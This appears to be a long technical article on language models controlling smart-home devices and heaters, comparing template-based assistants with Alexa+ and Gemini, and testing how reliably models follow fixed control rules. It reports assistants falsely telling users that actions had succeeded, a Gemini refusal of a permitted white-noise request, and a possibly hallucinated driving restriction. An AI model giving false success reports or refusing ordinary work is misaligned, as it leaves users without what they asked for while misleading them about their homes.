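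$$

The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Without the restriction | Setpoints only | Setpoints or "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't dry the air | 90% | impossible | 90% |
| Set 24 °C | 6% | 60% | 6% |
| Set 20 °C (no change) | 3% | 30% | 3% |
| Set 10 °C | 1% | 10% | 1% |

The model assigned a high probability to a refusal, but the schema cannot express one, so the chance that the heating changes rises from 7% to 70%. At a sampling temperature of zero, the software would always select 24 °C. A validator would pass the command because it looks normal.

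The same thing happens with the other two requests. The software blocks 90, so the model has to choose a value from 10 to 30, quite possibly 30. If the schema has a room field that allows only "living room", a request for the garage becomes a command for the living room. The model could avoid harm by repeating the current setpoint of 20 °C, but the surrounding code would then report a successful change, and the user would not learn that the request had not been carried out.

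The schema therefore needs at least two more actions. "Reject" should include a reason from a fixed list: value out of range, function not available, or room not served. Fixed code can turn the reason into a message, such as "This thermostat accepts 10 to 30 °C", so the model never has to state the limits. "Ask" should include a question, and the setpoint should not change until the user answers. The "none" option in Trail's lists serves the same purpose.

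Adding a "reject" option doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. The last column of the table assumes that all of the probability of refusing moves to "reject", which can be far from true. HomeBench's prompt offered `error_input` to every model, yet Qwen2.5-7B without examples didn't correctly reject any of the 6,765 invalid requests. Models also don't always ask the user when they can. On complaints that the home could resolve, *SimuHome* gave GPT-4.1 a tool for questioning the user and encouraged it to use the tool when unsure, but GPT-4.1 used it in only 10 of 28 failed cases.

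It is safer to let fixed code make as many of these decisions as it can. In *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a model first classifies a request as valid, invalid or mixed. If any part seems valid, the model writes commands, and code checks whether each one names an existing room, a device in that room and a function of that device. Commands that fail the check become errors, and the rest go ahead. If asked to switch on a bedroom lamp, set a missing kitchen dehumidifier and lock the front door, the system should switch on the lamp, lock the door and report that it found no dehumidifier.

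On 2,500 HomeBench instructions, this system rejected 87.04% of the invalid ones and got 58.56% of all instructions exactly right. The code catches every command for something that doesn't exist, so most of the invalid requests it missed probably became commands for something that does exist. Because this kind of check compares the command only with the home, "set the living room to 24 °C" passes even if the user asked for the garage. The three checks also ignore the value, so a setpoint of 90 °C would pass too. The *SMH-Bench* simulator avoids this second problem by checking types, ranges and options.

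For the thermostat, a programmer can narrow the first gap by loosening the schema. If the model may write any room and any number, it can copy "garage" and "90" straight from the request, and fixed code can then reject both with certainty. A strict schema forces the model to replace them with permitted values before any code checks them, which removes the evidence that the request was impossible. Even with the looser schema, the model might still write "living room" when the user said "garage".

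## Home assistants that moved from fixed commands to language models

Amazon and Google put language models into real homes while researchers were testing them in simulated ones. Amazon announced Alexa+, the successor to its Alexa assistant, in February 2025. In October 2025, Google opened early access to Gemini for Home, which replaces Google Assistant on its speakers and displays. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, a household that switches gets the new assistant on every compatible device, so it can't keep the old one on one speaker for comparison.

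### How the older assistants matched a command

An older assistant turns speech into text and then identifies the intent, which is a kind of request that programmers have provided for, such as setting a temperature or turning something on. Each intent has slots for the details. "Set the bedroom thermostat to 20 degrees" matches the intent for setting a temperature, with "bedroom thermostat" in the device slot and 20 in the value slot. Fixed code then looks up the device and sends it the command.

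A sentence template is the simplest way to find the intent. The template `set [the] {device} to {value} [degrees]` matches "set bedroom thermostat to 20" because square brackets mark optional words and braces mark slots. It doesn't match "it's cold in the bedroom". Other assistants learned from many example commands, each paired with an action, so they could handle more varied wording. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) puts Apple's Siri in this group and describes it as excellent on predefined tasks but weaker on complex or unfamiliar commands.

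With older assistants, developers had to anticipate exact phrases and users had to remember set patterns for each service, according to *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on All Things Distributed by Amazon's chief technology officer. These assistants also typically treat each sentence as a separate request, as *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) points out, so they can't match "a bit more" to an intent after a temperature change. But when no intent matches, the assistant replies that it can't help and leaves the heating unchanged.

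### From a sentence to a function call

Device makers already offer APIs (application programming interfaces), sets of functions that let other programs operate their products. When Amazon launched Alexa+, it said that language models don't support APIs by themselves, so it had built software that lets them call APIs, several in a row when needed. Amazon groups the APIs, systems and instructions for one type of task into what it calls an "expert". A router balances accuracy against speed by choosing a model for each request from a set that includes Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude.

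*How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), Digitpatrox's repost of an article from The Verge, gives the example "I want it dimmer in here and warmer". To carry this out, Alexa+ has to find two requests in the sentence, choose a function for the lights and another for the thermostat, and fill in a device and a value for each. The reporter found that it does adjust both. The functions and their inputs serve the same purpose as the old intents and slots, but a language model now chooses the functions and fills in the inputs.

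Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told The Verge that controlling devices through software calls gives the model another place to make mistakes, because it must get the syntax of each call exactly right. The model's choices can also vary between identical requests. Amazon acknowledged that unpredictable answers may be acceptable in a chat but not when controlling devices. As a remedy, it described grounding the model's answers to customers' questions in reliable information. Amazon's launch account doesn't explain how Alexa+ checks a command before a device carries it out.

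In Google's *Gemini for Home*, Akella (2025) told device makers that Gemini would reach the more than 800 million devices already connected through Google's cloud APIs and Matter, a shared smart-home standard. The makers didn't have to do anything to get conversational control, but Akella urged them to start testing immediately because the assistant would be only as good as their integrations. The warning is sensible because freer speech can lead to combinations of commands that a maker never tried.

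Google also split the work between two systems. Anish Kattukaran, Google Home's head of product, told The Verge in 2025 that a tightly constrained Gemini for Home was in charge, but that the more powerful Gemini Live might eventually run everything.

### The companies' case for the change

Executives at both companies told The New York Times, in an article The Indian Express carried in March 2026, that the original smart home had appealed mainly to a small group of technically skilled users. Kattukaran said his own family had never bothered with smart devices because they were complex. Daniel Rausch, who oversees Alexa, said Amazon wanted to eliminate the role of "home IT administrator".

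The new assistants are meant to let people describe what they want. Google's *Gemini for Home* gives the examples of turning off all the lights except those in the office and creating an automation by asking for the porch lights to come on and the front door to lock at sunset. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) describes a washing machine with 30 cycles. When the user mentions a dirty football shirt with a cold-wash label, Alexa+ picks a cold enzyme cycle with an extra rinse and a low spin.

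An independent trial supports much of this case. Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* found that Alexa+ could set the lights, thermostat and blinds in one command, where the old Alexa had needed three. When the reviewer remarked that the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ turned on the exhaust fan. It also understood his five-year-old son, whose pauses and repeated words had confused the old version. But it took weeks to recognise a motorised curtain that Siri could already control.

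Amazon reports that customers who upgrade use their smart-home controls nearly 50% more in the first month and set up twice as many routines (saved automations). This suggests that people find the controls easier to use, but the figures don't measure how often the right device did the right thing. Repeating a failed command could also raise the usage figure, depending on how Amazon counts.

### A test with new devices

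The New York Times columnist bought light bulbs and sensors and set them up with Alexa+. Four of his requests show how differently it could respond:

| Request | Reply from Alexa+ | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the porch light at 10 pm | created a routine | the routine worked |
| Fade the bedroom light over an hour until it shuts off | "OK" | the light went off without fading |
| Give an alert if the back door stays open for over 30 minutes | created a routine | the alarm worked, then sounded again hours later with the door shut |
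| Report movement in the garage only during a two-week trip | routines don't support date ranges | no such routine |

The last reply handled an out-of-set request well, because the columnist learned why he couldn't have the routine. The reply to the fading request was worse, because Alexa+ substituted a different action and let him believe it had understood. Amazon confirmed that it was working on a bug in dimming bulbs, but that doesn't establish whether the model chose the wrong function or the code behind the right function failed.

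The cause of the false alarm is also hard to identify. Once Alexa+ has created a routine, fixed code can run it without calling the model again. The second alarm could have come from a badly written routine, a faulty sensor or a lost signal when the door closed. A routine has one advantage over a command that the model interprets afresh each time, because the owner can inspect the routine and correct it once.

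Alexa+ hardly helped with the rest of the setup. The columnist had to install a separate app for each maker's devices, and the leak detector's maker took a day to send a verification email.

### False reports of success

In early September 2026, dozens of people with watches running Google's Wear OS complained that Gemini had stopped controlling their smart home devices. When they asked it to change the lights or air conditioning, nothing happened, but Gemini replied that it had carried out the action. Android Authority's *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (2026) noted that Gemini still worked on phones and smart speakers, and that the Google Home app still worked on the watches. According to *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026), Google had said by 18 September that the problem was fixed. Neither article gives a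 cause.

The missing action and the false report are separate faults. An ordinary software bug could have stopped Gemini on the watch from reaching any device. Gemini might then have generated its reply without calling a function, or the surrounding software might have reported a failed call to it as successful. Either way, someone who asks a watch to turn the heating off may leave for a week believing it is off.

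In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, the technology reviewer David Pogue describes trying Alexa+ in the summer of 2026. When he asked for the Dave Brubeck recording of "Take Five", Alexa+ played other artists and told him that the right song was playing. After hours of troubleshooting, he found that Alexa+ had registered his Spotify account as a free one, which doesn't allow requests for individual songs. An accurate error message would have led him to this account setting immediately.

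### Separating the model from the connection

To find out where a request failed, an engineer needs a record of the function calls and a reading of the device afterwards. Suppose that a user asks for 20 °C and the thermostat is online:

| Function call | Setpoint afterwards | Reply | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | unchanged | "Done" | the model, or a function missing from its list |
| set to 20 °C | unchanged | "I can't reach the thermostat" | the connection or the device's service |
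| set to 20 °C | unchanged | "Done" | the connection, and a reply that ignored the failure |
| set to 2 °C | 2 °C | "Done" | the model |

Users see at most the setpoint and the reply, so the first and third rows look the same to them. They can try the device's app, which tests part of the connection without the voice assistant. In July 2026, Nest owners' speakers said they couldn't reach the thermostat, but the Google Home app worked normally, so the owners knew their thermostats were still reachable. The owner who first reported the fault found that voice control worked again the next day, according to Android Authority's *Google Home users lose hands-free control of Nest Thermostats* (2026).

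That report doesn't show that a language model caused the fault. Voice commands and the app can reach the thermostat through different software, so either can fail while the other works. The Nest reply was accurate enough to direct people to the app. Google Assistant had a similar fault a year earlier. Android Authority's *Google says it's working to fix voice commands for your smart lights* (2025) reported that many users could operate their lights from the app but not by voice.

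A case from January 2026 points more clearly to the model as the cause. A user asked Gemini for Home to play white noise, and it replied that it could only broadcast messages. When the user persisted, it played the white noise. Android Authority's *You might need to argue with Gemini to get it to work* (2026) bases its account on a single Reddit post. Some other fault may have happened to clear at that moment, but an incorrect refusal by the model is a simpler explanation.

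The cause of the refusals that Horne describes in Android Auto, Google's software for cars, is less clear. After months of normal use, one driver began getting replies from Gemini that it couldn't control smart-home devices through Google Maps while driving. The cause could be a new safety restriction, a server fault or a limit that the model hallucinated.

### Old and new assistants compared

User reports can show that a fault exists but not how often it occurs, because nobody knows how many requests succeeded. Dozens of complaints could come from most of the affected watches or from a tiny fraction of them. Polls don't measure the failure rate either. In one on Horne's page, 29% of 598 voters called Gemini on Android Auto "too chatty and unreliable", but the voters chose to take part and gave opinions, not counts of failed commands.

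Pogue gave Alexa+ 135 tasks, and it got about half right. However, many of the tasks came from Amazon's list of suggested uses and had nothing to do with household devices, and he didn't give the same tasks to the old Alexa. Alexa+ could read the room temperature from his Ecobee thermostats but couldn't change it. Amazon replied that his experience was not typical and that it had begun fixing several of the bugs.

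Other observers disagree about which generation is more reliable. The Verge's reporter found that the old assistants nearly always turned on her lights if she used the lights' exact names, while Alexa+ repeatedly failed to run her coffee machine's routine. Dhruv Jain of the University of Michigan told her that his research had also found newer assistants less reliable, but the article gives no numbers. The Consumer Reports reviewer found the old Alexa so buggy that he started moving his home to other systems, but he decided to stop because of Alexa+.

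Controlled tests would settle this, but the published ones mostly compare language-model systems with one another. *AdaHome* (2026) and *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) both use Sasha, the 2023 research assistant, as a baseline. Masood and colleagues compared Trail with Sasha, *AdaHome* and several other research systems, but not with Alexa or Google Assistant. *Interacting with Alexa* studied the older Alexa with adults who have Down syndrome and left the comparison with Alexa+ to future work. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes an ongoing study of older adults with Echo speakers, but the study's main assistant, Robin, uses the researchers' own language model.

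These tests suggest where a language model adds risk. *AdaHome* found that extra reasoning on an already clear command makes the model more likely to invent something or depart from the request. In *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, one version of IoTGPT was told to save energy when nobody was home. It correctly turned off the appliances but also sent a command to the door lock.

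### Fixed commands first, a model second

If clear commands don't need a model, software can handle them with templates and save the model for everything else. Home Assistant, a free home-automation program, offers this design. Its own assistant, Assist, tries its fixed commands first and passes on only what it can't understand, as Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) explains. The same post gives a request for each path:

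| Step | "Turn on the kitchen light" | "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" |
|---|---|---|
| Template check | a sentence matches | no sentence matches |
| Interpretation | the template gives the action and the device | the model receives the request |
| Choice | none left to make | the model calls a function or asks the user first |
| Action | Home Assistant turns on the light | Home Assistant carries out the model's call |
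| Reply | fast, without the model | text from the model |

On the second path, the model calls a set of tools, as Home Assistant's *LLM* page describes. Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* (2024) explains that the default set builds on Assist and that users can extend it with their own intents. The model can therefore use many of the same functions as the templates. Assist can also pass recent commands to the model, so if Assist adds milk to a shopping list, the model can interpret "add rice" afterwards.

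Home Assistant has a setting called "Prefer handling commands locally". Its *Create a personality with AI* recommends the setting to people who value a fast response more than a reply in the model's chosen character. Users can also write their own sentences to trigger automations, such as "good night" to lower the heating, but according to Home Assistant, these work with outside models only when the setting is on.

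A little arithmetic shows the benefit. Let *m* be the share of requests that match a template, *e*<sub>f</sub> the fixed path's error rate on those requests, and *e*<sub>m</sub> the model's error rate on the same ones. Trying the templates first reduces the overall error rate by

$$
m\,(e_m - e_f) .
$$

As an invented example, if templates match 70% of requests and get 0.5% of those wrong, while the model would get 3% of the same requests wrong, using the templates lowers the overall error rate by 1.75 percentage points, or about 17 errors per 1,000 requests. The other 30% still go to the model, so people in the household can still phrase requests freely. The templates would increase errors only if they were less accurate than the model on the requests they match, for example because they were too loose.

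CE Pro's *Google Gemini Update Highlights the Challenges LLMs Can Face in Smart Homes* (2026) reports that Google made some home commands up to 1.5 seconds faster after users complained of delays. Matching a command to a template can also save time, because it avoids the wait for a model.

A command can still go to the language model when the fixed parser could have handled it. In the forum post *Conversation agent ignoring "Prefer handling locally"*, a Home Assistant user describes asking for the temperature in the attic. The fixed parser recognised the question as a `HassGetState` intent, with the sensor's name in a slot, and Assist alone answered correctly at once. With a language model connected and "Prefer handling locally" turned on, the same question took 30 seconds and got a wrong answer.

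A reply in another thread, *Voice Pipeline, command isn't processed locally*, suggests a possible reason. Responding to a user named Tobias who describes the same problem, it explains that a command may miss the fixed path if it isn't the first message in a conversation. The history resets after five minutes of inactivity. "Turn on the kitchen light" could therefore go to the model instead of the templates if someone says it three minutes after chatting with the assistant about dinner. In *"Prefer handling commands locally" during continued conversation*, a third user asked for the templates to apply to later messages too.

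A command such as "set the bedroom thermostat to 20 degrees" names the action, the device and the value, so it means the same thing at any point in a conversation. Fixed rules can't handle every message, though, because a short answer such as "the bedroom" may make sense only as a reply to the model's last question. A programmer could send every complete command to the fixed rules and leave fragments to the model.

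## A language model running a heater's on-off rule

Home Assistant's templates keep the language model away from commands that fixed code can already handle. Rojas-Ordoñez, Segura and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a model such a task in *Natural-Language Relay Control for a SISO Thermal Plant*. They wrote a hysteresis rule in English and had the model apply it, step by step, to a simulated oven. The target was 150 °C, plus or minus 10, so the heater should go on at 140 °C or below, go off at 160 °C or above, and otherwise keep its last action. The model is only supposed to follow this rule, so any departure from it is an error.

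### The oven and the prompt

The simulated oven follows a simple heat model. With *T* for the temperature and *u* for the heater's action, as before, the temperature at the next step is

$$
T_{k+1} = a\,T_k + b\,u_k .
$$

*a* is the share of its temperature that the oven keeps from one step to the next, and *b* is the rise the heater adds at each step. An oven that changes temperature slowly has an *a* close to 1. If the heater stays on, the temperature settles at *b*/(1 − *a*), which must be above 160 °C for the oven to reach the upper threshold.

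The system prompt, a fixed block of instructions, states the rule and its numerical thresholds. A second, short prompt adds the latest available temperature reading and the last action. That reading is one step old, so each decision comes a step late. The researchers gave the coded rule the same delay to keep the comparison fair.

The researchers ran the model on an ordinary desktop computer with Ollama, a program for running open-weight models locally. They name Llama 3 as an example but leave its size as a placeholder, which makes the test hard to repeat exactly. They set the sampling temperature to zero and stopped the output after one token. The validator accepts only 0 or 1, so it would reject an answer that began with "The". After a rejection, the software sends the same prompt again, and the researchers recommend two or three retries. If they all fail, the coded hysteresis rule supplies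 the action for that step.

The table traces six steps with invented values, *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 3, and shows the output that the rule requires.

| Step | Oven | Reading in the prompt | Last action | Correct output | Oven at next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159.0 °C | 157.6 °C | 1 | 1 (keep) | 160.4 °C |
| 2 | 160.4 °C | 159.0 °C | 1 | 1 (keep) | 161.8 °C |
| 3 | 161.8 °C | 160.4 °C | 1 | 0 (at or above 160) | 160.2 °C |
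| 4 | 160.2 °C | 161.8 °C | 0 | 0 (at or above 160) | 158.6 °C |
| 5 | 158.6 °C | 160.2 °C | 0 | 0 (at or above 160) | 157.0 °C |
| 6 | 157.0 °C | 158.6 °C | 0 | 0 (keep) | 155.5 °C |

The delay lets the oven reach 161.8 °C before the heater turns off. The readings at steps 2 and 6 are almost the same, and the last action determines the correct output, as with the thermostat.

### What the simulation found

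In the validation run, the model's output matched the coded rule at every step, and both controllers switched the heater 20 times. The same sawtooth pattern of heating and cooling continued to the end of a 1,000-step run.

The researchers then added random noise to the readings, and the number of switches rose only to 21. The English rule filters out the noise, as they say, but only because its thresholds are 20 °C apart, and the coded rule has the same gap.

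In a third test, Rojas-Ordoñez and colleagues removed the instruction to keep the last action and used a single threshold of 150 °C. The heater switched 58 times instead of 20, which would wear out a real one sooner. The oven also spent 92% of the time between 140 and 160 °C, up from 70%. That is a large improvement, though they call it slight, and the simpler rule might be better for a heater that tolerates frequent switching. Coded versions of the two rules should differ in much the same way, so the test illustrates why engineers use hysteresis but reveals little about the model.

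The paper contradicts itself about rejected outputs. It reports none in the validation run, but its descriptions of the graphs mention a few mismatches with the coded rule at steps where the validator rejected the output and the fallback took over. According to the conclusion, the model agreed with the rule on "most steps". The mismatches are odd because the fallback applies the same coded rule, so the steps it handles should count as agreement. Perhaps these passages describe another run. The full agreement is a result from one run, and the researchers leave statistics over many runs to future work.

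### How much 1,000 correct steps prove

Suppose that the model made no errors in 1,000 steps, and treat each step as an independent trial with error probability *p*. The chance of a perfect run is then

$$
(1-p)^{1000},
$$

which is still 5% when *p* is 0.3%. By the usual 95% standard, a perfect run can't rule out an error rate of up to about 0.3%. A heater controller that decides once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, so that rate would mean about four errors a day.

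The evidence is weaker still because the steps are not independent. With the invented values above, the oven repeats the same cycle every 32 steps. A run of 1,000 steps would contain about 31 cycles with nearly the same readings, and a model that handles one cycle correctly will probably handle the next. Most steps are also easy, because the correct output repeats the last action. The output had to change at only 20 steps in the validation run. By the same calculation, getting all 20 right is compatible with an error rate of up to 14% on those decisions.

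The effect of errors also depends on whether they occur singly or in a row. In the invented oven, one wrong 1 above the upper threshold makes the next temperature 3 °C higher than it should be, and the model can correct the error at the next step. A wrong 1 at 145 °C, while the oven is cooling, has a longer effect because the next prompt gives the last action as 1. The rule then keeps the heater on until the oven reaches 160 °C, though the temperature stays within its normal range.

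A run of errors above 160 °C is the dangerous case, because the temperature would climb towards 300 °C. A model that gets one reading above the threshold wrong may well get the next one wrong too, because the two prompts differ by only a degree or so. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.3% would almost never produce five in a row.

For a rule this small, testing every prompt is better than running a long simulation. Readings from 100.0 to 200.0 °C in steps of 0.1 °C, each with two possible last actions, make 2,002 different prompts. At one second per prompt, a computer could try them all in 34 minutes and compare every output with the coded rule. This would replace the estimate with a complete check, provided the model always gives the same output for the same prompt.

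### Whether a sampling temperature of zero makes outputs repeatable

A language model's output can vary even at a temperature of zero, as it did in the ThermoLLM tests, although Rojas-Ordoñez and colleagues say that this setting and the one-token limit together make it deterministic. The setting removes chance from the choice of token, but the token probabilities can change slightly between requests, and occasionally this changes which token is most probable.

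Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the rounding loses the 0.1, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server that runs a language model groups requests from several users into a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions for each request. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see, so to them the output seems to vary for no reason. This happens on both ordinary processors and graphics chips (GPUs).

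*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a fixed random seed doesn't guarantee the same response, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the GPUs can also change a model's responses. A heater that gets its decisions from a cloud service could therefore behave differently when the provider's traffic or equipment changes.

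The simulated oven avoided most of this, because a local model that serves one heater always has a batch of one. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested such a setup with two programs for running models, llama.cpp and vLLM. Ollama was originally built on llama.cpp, so the results are relevant here. The researchers ran 80 tasks twice in each of ten configurations, one request at a time and with a sampling temperature of zero. All 277,280 tokens and their probabilities were the same in both runs.

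The outputs were repeatable only while the programs computed every prompt from scratch. By default, most such programs save time by storing their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reusing them when the next prompt begins the same way. With reuse on, Qwen2.5-7B took a different course than it did with recomputation in 37.4% of tasks. This rose to 82.5% with a compressed version of the model, which stored its internal numbers in about four bits instead of 16. Compression is common for models on home computers. The outputs became repeatable again when the researchers reset the stored calculations to the same state before each run. The output thus depends on both the prompt and what the program has processed before, but a controller's log would normally contain only the prompt.

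The heater's prompts all begin with the same rule, so this kind of reuse would affect them. However, the percentages don't apply to the heater, because it needs only a single token, while each of those tasks took about ten requests and one changed token could alter everything after it. Whether the heater's token changes depends mainly on how close the model's second choice is to its first in probability.

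A language model gives each token a score, called a logit, before it calculates probabilities. If the top score exceeds the second by *d*, the top token has a share of

$$
\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}
$$

of the probability that the two tokens have between them. The next table gives the results for the four-bit model, with the narrowest margins combined into one row.

| Margin *d* | Top token's share | Positions where reuse changed the token |
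|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 50 to 52% | 19 of 42 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 52 to 57% | 22 of 90 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 57 to 73% | 20 of 246 |
| 1 to 3 | 73 to 95% | 4 of 629 |
| above 3 | over 95% | 0 of 8,038 |

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a similar pattern on several kinds of chip. The variation was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

The on-off command is therefore most likely to vary at readings where the model gives on and off similar probabilities, probably those close to 140 and 160 °C. An occasional change there does little harm, since the heater switches a step early or late, as it would with a noisy sensor. A change at 150 °C would be more of a problem, because the model should repeat its last action there and a different token would switch the heater unnecessarily.

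Limiting the model to one token gives its output fewer chances to vary, but makes any change more serious. According to *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, a summary of the Thinking Machines work, 1,000 identical requests to a large model produced 80 different outputs, but the first 102 tokens were the same in all of them. A heater controller that stopped after one token would have produced no variation on that prompt. In a long answer, a changed token often leaves the conclusion intact. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, reuse changed the text of 45.4% of answers to 500 maths problems, but only 12 answers went from right to wrong or the reverse. The heater's one token is the action, so if the token changes, the heater does something else.

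Engineers can make served models repeatable if they accept slower responses. SGLang, another program for running models, has a mode in which batch size does not affect the output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' own version. Either version is easily fast enough for a heater that needs one token a minute. On a local computer, turning off the reuse of earlier calculations may be enough to make the output repeatable.

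*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what to record to repeat a run exactly, including the model and software versions, the numerical precision, the stored calculations and how the server forms batches. A change to any of these would be a reason to run the heater's 2,002 prompts again.

Sending the same prompt again after an invalid answer can help only if the output varies, which the researchers' settings are supposed to prevent. If the output is perfectly repeatable, the two or three retries will return the same invalid answer and only delay the fallback. It would make more sense to go to the fallback at once, as ThermoLLM does, or to change the prompt before retrying.

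A model can give the same output every time and still be wrong. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions because one-letter answers are easy to check for both consistency and correctness. A 0 or 1 is just as easy to check, and a heater needs both checks. If the model consistently gave the wrong output at one temperature, the error would recur in every cycle.

### Valid but wrong

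The validator can't catch such a mistake, because it checks only the form of the output. If the model outputs 0 at 139.2 °C, the software neither retries nor calls the fallback, and the oven keeps cooling until the model outputs 1.

A program that chose on or off at random at every step would also pass this validator every time, so the validation run, which had no rejected outputs, shows only that the model followed the format. The only evidence that it followed the rule is the comparison with the coded version. The run also didn't test the fallback, because the fallback never had to act.

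A validator that computed the whole rule would make the model redundant, but a looser check would leave the model some choice. For example, code could force the heater off at 165 °C or above and on at 135 °C or below, and accept the model's output in between. In the invented oven, with up-to-date readings, the temperature would not overshoot either limit by more than about 2 °C, whatever the model did. The check wouldn't prevent needless switching, but a minimum on-off time like the one in Nest thermostats would limit it.

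If the program running the model reports token probabilities, software could also hand the decision to the fallback whenever the top token's probability is below 95%. *Same Request, Different Answer* found no changes above that level. This would catch most of the unstable outputs, but not wrong answers that the model gives a high probability.

### What the model adds

The fallback controller is the same rule that the model imitates. If the two agree at every step, an engineer could remove the model without affecting the oven's temperature. The controller would also respond faster and need far less computing power. Better performance in this test therefore leaves less reason to use the model to control the temperature.

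Rojas-Ordoñez and colleagues see the main benefit for people who can't program, who can read, check and change the rule themselves. Operators often describe a control policy in words, and here the model follows that description directly. An operator could write "make the controller less sensitive" to widen the gap between the thresholds, without touching the source code. The researchers recommend the approach for teaching and quick prototypes, but acknowledge that the model adds no guarantee of stability beyond the rule's own. For faster or more complex equipment, they suggest that a model might work better as a supervisor.

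A readable rule is useful, especially in a classroom. But the researchers didn't test whether operators could edit the prompt successfully, or whether the model would interpret "less sensitive" sensibly. They got reliable behaviour by replacing vague phrases such as "too hot" with exact numbers. An operator who wants the same reliability would have to edit the numbers 140 and 160, which a settings screen with two boxes also allows.

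Editing the prompt also leaves the coded fallback out of date. If an operator raises the upper threshold in the English rule from 160 to 170 °C, the fallback still uses 160 °C. At 165 °C with the heater on, the model should keep heating, but if its output is invalid, the fallback will switch the heater off. Somebody has to change both versions of the rule each time, even though the English rule was meant to spare the operator from editing code.

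Kernács and Hornyák (2025), in *LLM-Based Querying and Prognostic Evaluation in Industrial Control Systems*, suggest a different benefit, concluding that a language model could generalise beyond predefined rules. They connected a model to a simulated industrial system and compared it with rule-based controllers in normal operation, during faults and with unexpected inputs. Their conference abstract gives no figures. If a model handled a broken sensor better than the rule, that would be a reason to use one. But the model would have to override the rule to do so, and a test that scores agreement with the rule would count the override as an error.

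If the aim is only to let people state the rule in English, the model doesn't have to run at every step. It could read the operator's sentence once and return the lower and upper thresholds. Code would check that the lower threshold is below the upper one and that both are within the oven's limits. The operator would then confirm the thresholds before the oven began to heat, and could catch the error if the model had misread a phrase such as "less sensitive". The ordinary hysteresis rule would run the heater with the new thresholds, so there would be no second version of the rule to keep up to date.

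## Six chat models following a fixed rule table

The heater's rule had only two thresholds and one remembered action. A longer procedure gives a model more chances to make mistakes, because the model has to look up many values, carry results from one step to the next and stop at the right point. *Deterministic Compliance Failures in Large Language Models* (Kanagawa, 2026) tested six chat models on a procedure of this kind for correcting a PID controller's settings. One model followed it correctly in all four test cases, and another failed all four.

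Toyoji Kanagawa, an independent researcher in Japan, first programmed the procedure for his master's thesis in 1987. When he tried to rebuild it with an AI assistant, mainly Gemini Flash, the model kept rewriting the logic, and he finished the program himself. He came to suspect that language models can't follow an exact specification. To test this, he had the models carry out the procedure without writing code and compared their answers with his program's.

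### Fuzzy inference

After a disturbance, a controlled process's output swings above and below the target until the controller settles it. Kanagawa compares the sizes of these swings. For example, the ratio α₁ is the area of the first downward swing as a percentage of the area of the first upward swing. The procedure uses five such ratios to calculate a correction to one of the controller's three gains, Kp, Ki or Kd, which weight its proportional, integral and derivative terms.

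Fuzzy inference grades how well a measurement fits several overlapping labels, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), rather than using a single cutoff, such as counting every ratio above 20% as "big". In Kanagawa's tables, an α₁ of 24% fits the label VB, presumably "very big", with a grade of 1, and the label B, "big", with a grade of 0.7. Rules then combine the graded labels into an output, such as "if α₄ is big and α₅ is big, the correction to Kd is big". The label with the highest grade usually decides the correction, and the procedure averages when two labels tie. Every grade comes from a table, so the same ratios always give the same correction.

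### One case through the tables

Each model received the rules and tables as a PDF, Kanagawa's *Fuzzy Inference Engine Specification for PID Auto-Tuning Control* (2026). The tables sort each ratio into a numbered row and give that row's grade for every label. In the first test case, the ratios α₁ to α₅ were 23.97, 16.74, 38.10, 69.84 and 5.24. This is the correct route:

| Stage | Lookup | Result |
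|---|---|---|
| I | α₄ is below 100, so row 0 | all grades are 0, short of the required 0.8; go on |
| II | α₃ is below 100, so row 0 | the best grade is 0.2, short of the required 0.8; go on |
| Branch | is α₂ at least as large as α₁? | no, so skip stage III |
| IV, input | α₁ is between 20 and 25, so row 21 | VB has the highest grade, 1 |
| IV, output | VB peaks at row 21 of the output table | raise Ki by 20 and stop |

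If stage I or II finds a correction with a grade of at least 0.8, the procedure must stop there. Tests 3 and 4 check this early exit.

Test 2 checks the averaging with an α₂ that falls in row 18, where the labels B and SB both have a grade of 0.9. B leads to row 20 of the output table and SB to row 18. The model has to average the two row numbers, rounding up any fraction. The result is row 19, which gives a correction of 15.

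### The scores

Kanagawa asked each model to explain the specification, then to carry it out and log its lookups. A model passed only if its route, intermediate values and final correction all matched those of his program.

| Model | Test 1 (stages I, II, IV) | Test 2 (I, II, III) | Test 3 (I) | Test 4 (I, II) | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 of 4 |
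| ChatGPT Free | pass | fail | pass | pass | 3 of 4 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | pass | fail | pass | pass | 3 of 4 |
| Gemini Think | fail | pass | pass | pass | 3 of 4 |
| Copilot Smart | fail | pass | pass | fail | 2 of 4 |
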